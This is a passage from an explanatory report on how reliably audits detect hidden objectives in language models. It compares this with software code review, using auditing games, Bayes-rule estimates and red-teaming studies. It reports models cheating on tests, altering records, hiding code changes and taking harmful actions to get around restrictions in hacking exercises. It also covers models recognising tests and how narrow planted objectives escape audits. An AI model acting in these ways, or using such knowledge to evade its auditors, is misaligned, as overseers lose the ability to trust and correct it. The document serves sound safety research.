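At least the last two of these involve getting around restrictions, a behaviour Anthropic had already reported, so it would be wrong to count them as misses. Its April system card for Mythos Preview said monitoring had found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page in an outside summary of the card. OpenAI's disclosure alone doesn't establish a miss either, because earlier tests might already have shown that its models were willing to break out.

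Biased reasoning itself is a better example of something that audits overlooked. Anthropic hadn't been tracking it closely before the incidents. Afterwards, the company built 12 scenarios to elicit biased reasoning, ran each five times per model and had an AI grader score the results from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst. Most of the older models tested, going back to the Claude 4 series, had median scores of about 5 to 7, while Mythos 5 had a median of 4. The tendency had been present in several released models before anyone measured it, much as old vulnerabilities remain in programs that many people have searched.

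Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted way to succeed. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because an AI auditor adapted the scenario to provoke misbehaviour. But if the test had existed earlier, behaviour this common would have been hard to overlook.

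New scenarios have revealed other problems. In July, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog described four more ways in which leading models misbehaved in simulations. Its examples include agents that altered records or hid a code change.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its current models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can bring out the behaviour in a model prone to it, which makes the other models' zeros more informative. The margin of error on the 38% suggests about 50 runs. If each of the other models also had 50, their true rates could still be as high as about 6%.

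### How many tests a rare behaviour needs

The earlier formula for independent reviewers also applies to tests of a model. If the model shows a behaviour on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which falls quickly as the behaviour gets rarer.

| Share of prompts that produce the behaviour | 100 tests | 2,100 tests | 30,000 tests |
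|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 19% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |

The audit that caught the overt saboteurs used about 2,100 transcripts. Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview was similar in size, with 2,300 sessions, according to *Section 4a* of the same outside summary. An audit of this size would probably miss a behaviour that appears on one prompt in 10,000. A model that answered a million such prompts a day would show it about 100 times.

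The formula also gives an upper limit when the behaviour never appears. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with no occurrences solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 2,100 tests, that is about 0.14%, or one prompt in 700. At a million prompts a day, that rate would still allow about 1,400 occurrences daily.

Repeated tests of the same scenario make the limit less reliable. The 2,300 sessions in the Mythos Preview audit covered only about 1,150 scenarios. If the scenario alone determined whether the model misbehaved, the repeats would add no information and the limit would rise from 0.13% to 0.26%.

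More seriously, the limit applies only to prompts like those tested. The first three incidents at Anthropic occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 2,100 of those transcripts at random would have had a 9% chance of seeing any of the six. But in AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs, so 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing it. The behaviour was rare in Anthropic's records largely because few runs involved the situation that produced it.

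### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Developers can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so this chance might be one in 50 for one prompt and one in a billion for another. An ordinary test that runs each prompt once would probably record both as safe.

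The researchers look at the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts and how they rise as the set grows. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. By assuming the pattern continues, a developer who had never seen the behaviour could forecast that the riskiest of ten million prompts would produce it one time in ten.

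Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and trying to gain power. If the same held for an audit of 2,100 prompts, its forecast would extend to about two million.

But the forecast depends on which prompts the developer starts with. A sample of ordinary coding questions would be a poor basis for predicting what a model does after 20 hours of failing at an impossible hacking exercise. The developer also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't help with an objective nobody has thought of.

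### Tests that models can recognise

Even a well-chosen scenario may give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how realistic Petri's coding audits are. They showed an AI judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, which would be about 50% if audits were indistinguishable from real use.

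Petri's standard audits had a win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. These averages come from 50 audits in which the target had to fix a program but faced a test it couldn't honestly pass. The researchers compared each audit with 25 transcripts of Kissane's use of Claude Code, so the figures might differ for other users or kinds of work.

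Realistic materials helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. In an audit where the target learned it was about to be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Developers may therefore find it especially hard to build convincing tests of the behaviour that worries them most.

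In Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the outside summary. The model also remarked on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase more to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently than to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

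A model won't necessarily behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the audits became more realistic. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the margin of error was wide. These results don't rule out a larger effect, because most of the improved audits were still recognisable as tests, and a model might change its behaviour only when it rates a situation as almost certainly real.

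*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In later tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously. It cautioned that the models might have recognised the evaluation and changed their behaviour, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

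Suspecting a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. People usually worry that the model will behave better, which would make an audit too reassuring. In the hacking exercises, suspicion seems to have made the model behave worse. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in Anthropic's reconstruction, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. It was right in the reconstruction, but in the original incident it had reasoned the same way about real systems.

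This makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake, and were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. That would point to better training if the models' written reasoning reliably showed what they had concluded, but Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning sometimes didn't.

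## Whether the software rates carry over to hidden objectives

The expert reviewers of Pvote missed one of three planted bugs in 100 lines of readable code. A language model is far larger, and nobody can read its weights the way they can read a program, so its auditors should presumably expect to miss even more.

This argument doesn't depend on an exact rate. It rests on two facts, that reviewers miss planted flaws and that models are larger and harder to read than code. It also rests on a much less certain assumption, that nothing else about models makes up for the difference.

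Detection rates from software may not carry over to models, since DARPA's competition suggests that planted flaws are a poor guide even to natural flaws in the same code. It's also unclear which rate to use, because in the two online code review experiments, between 3% and 81% of reviewers found a given flaw, depending on the flaw and on what the researchers had told them.

### What auditors have to search

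Auditors mostly don't work by reading a model's weights, so it matters less that the weights are unreadable. Size alone also explained little in the code review experiments.

Size matters when auditors have to search everything, which for a model means every possible input. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely by querying it, so auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant. A query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no others unless the auditors make further assumptions. Casper and colleagues compare auditing by queries alone to judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

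Their example of what internal access could add is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, auditors can support the claim that it doesn't do this only by collecting conversations without such flattery. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had expressed conservative or liberal views, because a model can't adapt its answers to information that isn't in its internal activity.

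In practice, such evidence depends on how good the classifier is, and the white-box tools in AuditBench added little to ordinary chat. The argument from size therefore still applies, because auditors have to choose a few thousand inputs from a practically unlimited supply, even though they don't have to read billions of numbers.

### One objective, many behaviours

A coding mistake often affects one function, while an objective can influence everything a model does. Anthropic's first model had learned 52 errors to exploit, and they affected recipes, poems and computer code. If an auditor had only a 5% chance of noticing each of 52 unrelated oddities, the chance of noticing at least one would be

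1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

But noticing an oddity is easier than explaining it. According to Anthropic, the team that could only query the model spent more than 70 researcher-hours on it and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. When the team asked the model to rate its own tendency to flatter from 1 to 10, it gave an average of 8.5, but the team never found the cause. Without seeing the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd habit separately.

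A narrow objective gives auditors far fewer clues than a broad one. Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty to a politician, and scripted questioning exposed it only when the auditors knew the politician's name. Someone who wanted to hide a loyalty from auditors would presumably make it narrow too.

### Reruns, comparisons and training data

Auditors can question a model thousands of times and start afresh each time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this makes AI systems well suited to black-box audits, and that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It also fails if the developer later changes the model's instructions, tools or filters, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "configuration drift".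 People can rerun software just as easily, so the ability to repeat tests is no reason to expect AI auditors to do better than a fuzzer.

Comparing a model with an earlier version is more promising. The Rice students weren't allowed to compare the altered voting program with the original, but a developer usually has a copy of the model from before the latest stage of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to compare the two. The researchers fed both versions 10,000 passages of random web text, averaged the differences in internal activity over the first few words, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, words like "culinary" came up even though the passages were unrelated to baking.

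The researchers tested 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs. Compared with AI agents that could only chat with the models, an agent that also had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

But this comparison needs a clean earlier version. If an objective developed gradually over a long period of training, most of the other changes in that period would be ones the developer wanted. A comparison can also flag benign models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor could have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. But their two benign models also misbehaved more than the released version, so the same comparison might have flagged them too.

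Training data gave the human teams their biggest advantage in Anthropic's game. The documents describing the errors made up only one in 10,000 of the texts the teams received, yet the three successful teams found them after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The team that took ten hours had access to the weights but only queried the model and searched the data. Anthropic later found that a basic search by meaning would also have worked. A search for a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" returned one of the documents about the errors as the 20th result.

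Auditors can sometimes learn from training data why a model behaves as it does. Code review has no close equivalent, because a reviewer may be able to work out what a program does from its source file, but not always why. However, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, received training data by January 2026.

### Why an objective is hard to confirm

Some malicious software also behaves normally during tests. The Rice students wrote malicious code that did nothing until enough people had voted. But they had to write that condition into the code, where a reviewer could find it. A model may instead recognise a test from general cues that nobody wrote down.

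Auditors of models also have no equivalent of the crashes that confirmed software flaws in DARPA's competition. Anthropic counts something as an objective only if the model pursues it consistently across a wide range of situations, including ones that did not come up in training, so a single conversation can't establish that a model has a hidden objective.

To check that they had successfully planted the hidden objective, Anthropic's researchers told the model about newly invented reward model errors. In one test, they showed it several news articles, including one with the invented claim that reward models score answers higher when they are formatted as computer code. They then asked about a different article, on solar panels, and the model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. They ran similar tests with invented preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, to make sure the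 model wasn't just following any suggestion.

An auditor who already suspected the right objective could run a similar test, but it would be much less useful to an auditor who had no idea what the objective was. The result is also a difference in rates, which someone has to interpret. Auditors could therefore dismiss real evidence more easily than if the software had crashed, and could more easily raise false alarms like those in the sandbagging game.

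Software auditors can use public catalogues of weaknesses, but there is no agreed list of the kinds of objective a model might have. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found hardly any standardisation between their categories. Some systems sort reports by type of flaw, others by the harm caused or the attacker's tactics. The paper defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy, so what counts as a flaw can depend on the developer's policies.

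A better list of possible hidden behaviours would help people measure coverage. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and nobody can say what share of the possible ones they represent. Such a list wouldn't necessarily help auditors find more, just as checklists didn't noticeably help code reviewers.

### The closest software case

Anthropic compares a model with a hidden objective to a corporate spy who does good work while secretly pursuing power. The closest equivalent in software is malicious code written by an insider who knows how colleagues review code. Unlike an accidental bug, this code is designed to look innocent so that it passes review.

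There is much less evidence about malicious code planted by insiders than about accidental bugs. On average, a pair of Rice students found between two thirds and five sixths of the malicious changes, and the best AI model in the first round of the compiled-program tests found 49% of the backdoors. The first figure comes from student sabotage of one small program and the second from backdoors that weren't well hidden, so both may overstate how often an audit would catch a skilled insider.

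Other kinds of audit offer little reassurance about deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Their four proposed levels of AI audit separate fraud from honest error. The lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and would not detect any intentional concealment by the company. The highest level is meant to detect deliberate deception, but they consider it infeasible today. These levels concern dishonest companies, whereas a model with a hidden objective could deceive an honest company as well as its auditors.

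The insider comparison also fits some hidden objectives better than others. An employee who secretly trains a model to be loyal to a politician is committing ordinary insider sabotage. An objective that arises from flawed training begins as an accident, more like a bug, though the model may then conceal it as an insider would. Other unwanted tendencies aren't concealed at all. Several released Claude models showed biased reasoning before Anthropic measured it, and it seems to have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had tested for it.

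Tendencies that nobody is hiding probably have very different detection rates from loyalties that someone designed to escape notice. Experience with accidental software bugs may be a reasonable guide to how long people overlook the first kind, but it will be too optimistic for the second.

### Do planted objectives resemble real ones?

Auditing games measure detection in models directly, so they don't rely on the comparison with software, but the objectives they test are ones that researchers planted. A planted secret loyalty would closely resemble one that someone trained into a model in a real attack, apart from the skill and effort involved. It's much less clear how closely planted objectives resemble ones that arise by accident.

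Planting an objective can make it unrealistically easy to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its training documents stated the objective outright, whereas the data behind an objective that arises naturally may never mention it. The documents also appeared next to one another in the data and reused invented names. One team found them by searching for the name "Carlos Mendoza", though it was about to try better keywords that would also have worked.

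The traces in internal activity are probably partly an artefact too. The researchers who found them suspect they come from training a model heavily on a single subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, but sometimes also stopped the model from learning the planted behaviour properly. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the method of reading these traces as depending on a very obvious signal, and proposes comparing the two versions' predictions instead, including those for unlikely words. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so the results from the 33 models probably overstate how well auditors could detect a natural objective from such traces.

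But planting can also make an objective harder to find. Researchers usually train their models not to confess the objective, and a model that picks one up by accident may not learn to hide it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting can also damage a model. One set of models had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, and their training had taught them to answer with a single word. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons, which left an auditor with less evidence.

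The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. This restored much of their ability to hold a conversation. In a separate group of 19 models with planted quirks, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but the models had also been trained in different ways, so the loss of knowledge may not be the reason the quirks were harder to find.

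One remedy is to blend the altered model with the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after planting, the blended model has the weights

(1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where q is between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the model has the full planted behaviour and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but removes most of the damage.

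Few earlier projects checked for such damage. Of the 11 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, all measured whether the model showed the planted behaviour, but only four fully reported whether it had kept its general knowledge. Anthropic's first game and AuditBench were not among the four. Treutlein and colleagues, whose study wasn't in the review, tested their saboteurs on several measures of ability and found no significant loss.

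Auditing games have biases in both directions, so nobody knows whether they overstate or understate detection of natural objectives. Software researchers can compare planted flaws with real ones discovered later, but AI researchers have very few confirmed natural cases. The best documented is Mythos 5's harmful behaviour in hacking exercises, where Anthropic's pre-release audit gave no warning of how serious the problem was. This is a reason to doubt the more encouraging game results, though a single case is weak evidence about the detection rate.

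### Methods borrowed from software security

AI auditing researchers who draw on software security mostly borrow its methods, not its detection rates. Casper and colleagues take their terms for levels of access from software testing and add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone. Auditing games support this claim for access to training data, but the results for white-box tools are mixed.

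In 2021, while lobbying on a draft law, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues criticise this claim as unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for source code than for other kinds of access, since a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, but it isn't an argument against giving auditors the weights or the training data.

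Longpre and colleagues adapt the way security researchers report vulnerabilities. After consulting 49 experts, they built a form that lets someone send one report to several AI developers and public databases, which is useful because some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. A good reporting system should bring in more findings, but like a bug bounty, it can't show how many flaws remain undiscovered.

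Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that AI red teams should use cybersecurity's decades of testing experience. They want red teams to examine the whole system around a model, starting before anyone builds it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend attacking systems as penetration testers do, but they warn that a government's hackers might succeed where testers imitating them fail.

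Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six red-teaming exercises and about 100 research papers, and found no agreement on what red-teaming covers, who should do it or how to judge its success. All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. They think red-teaming is useful and often found problems that more systematic methods had missed, but they say presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

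The less settled scope of AI red-teaming is a serious obstacle to transferring a detection rate from software. Penetration tests vary a great deal, but a client and a tester can at least agree on which machines to attack and what counts as breaking in. A detection rate for AI red-teaming would mean very little unless it was reported with the model version, the time and access the testers had, and the behaviours they were looking for.

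### From a clean audit to a probability

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they detect 33% of hidden objectives, they catch 33 of the 100 and clear the other 67, along with all 900 sound models. A cleared model then has a 67 in 967 chance of having a hidden objective, or 6.9%. In general, if p is the chance before the audit, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance after a clean audit as

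p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table shows the results when there are no false alarms.

| Chance before the audit | After a clean audit, detection rate 33% | Detection rate 75% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 4.8% |

A clean report lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective very little if the auditors are weak, and a lot if they are good. Even with good auditors, the result depends on the probability before the audit. A model that started at 50% and passed an audit with a 95% detection rate is more likely to have a hidden objective than one that started at 1% and was never audited.

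The range of software results is too wide to be much use here. If 3% and 81% were both plausible detection rates for an AI audit, an audit that found nothing could reduce a 10% chance of a hidden objective to anywhere between 9.7% and 2.1%.

False alarms further weaken a clean report as evidence, because auditors who flag some sound models clear fewer of them. At the rates from the sabotaged research game, 51% detection and 31% false alarms, a 10% chance that a model is unsound would fall to 7.3% after a clean report. With no false alarms, it would fall to 5.2%.

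A single detection rate can also hide differences between objectives. Suppose auditors find 90% of broad objectives and 10% of narrow ones, and a model has a 5% chance of having each kind. After a clean audit, the chance of a broad objective drops to 0.5%, but the chance of a narrow one is still 4.7%. The total risk has roughly halved, and nearly all of what remains comes from narrow objectives.

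### When two auditors share a blind spot

Hiring a second auditor is an obvious way to raise the detection rate. If two auditors each detect 60% of hidden objectives and their misses are unrelated, together they detect

1 − 0.4² = 84%

Now suppose that 30% of hidden objectives are invisible to both. To reach 60% overall, each auditor must detect 60/70, or about 86%, of the visible ones. Together they miss only about 2% of those, but they still miss all of the invisible ones, so their combined rate is

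0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.6/0.7)²] ≈ 69%

More auditors with the same blind spot could never get above 70%.

| Clean audits | Combined detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 60% | 4.3% |
| Two auditors, unrelated misses | 84% | 1.7% |
| Two auditors, shared blind spot | 69% | 3.4% |
| Any number of auditors, shared blind spot | At most 70% | At least 3.2% |

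Experience with software suggests that different auditors normally miss some of the same flaws. All seven systems in DARPA's competition missed the same 14% of the planted flaws, and the auditors of sabotaged research also shared many misses.

Some blind spots come from how people organise the work. Feffer and colleagues describe red-teaming by crowds of volunteers or paid workers who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. They tended to focus on areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. More participants under the same conditions would probably have focused on the same areas. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English, so most tests would share a blind spot if a model behaved differently in other languages.

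When two auditors both find nothing, their reports don't show whether they share a blind spot. Capture-recapture relies on the overlap between auditors' findings, and here there are no findings to compare. Both auditors would find nothing if the model were sound, but also if neither had looked in the right place. A second audit is therefore likely to add more if it uses different people, tools and access. If the first auditors questioned the model, the next ones could search its training data.

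### What would have to come from AI audits

Software data can supply some of what an estimate for AI audits needs, but not the most important figures.

| What the estimate needs | Software data | Planted models |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a hidden objective was before the audit | No help | No help |
| Detection rate for each kind of objective | Only a warning that rates vary widely | Can measure it |
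| False alarm rate | No help | Can measure it if benign models are included |
| How much a second auditor adds | Usually less than the formula for independent auditors predicts | Can measure it |
| Effect of knowing that there is something to find | Probably raises the rate | Can measure it |
| Difference between planted and natural cases | Can be large | Can't measure it alone |

The first row shows a real difference between the two fields. Nearly every large program has vulnerabilities, so software auditors mainly need to know how many they missed, whereas a model may have no hidden objective. Studies of old software and of models with planted objectives can't show how common hidden objectives are.

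Planted models could supply most of the other figures, especially if auditors encountered them in their ordinary work. A developer could occasionally replace the model due for an audit with a saboteur or a harmless altered version, without telling the auditors. The auditors would have their usual deadline, tools and access, and wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Keeping them unaware matters because a sentence or two of instruction made a large difference in the 2022 code review experiment.

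Treutlein and colleagues came fairly close to this by running Petri with the same settings as in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, but Bowman knew it was a game. The altered models would also have stood out in a real audit, because even the benign ones misbehaved unusually often. Planted models need to match ordinary ones except for the hidden objective, or the test will measure how well auditors recognise a planted model.
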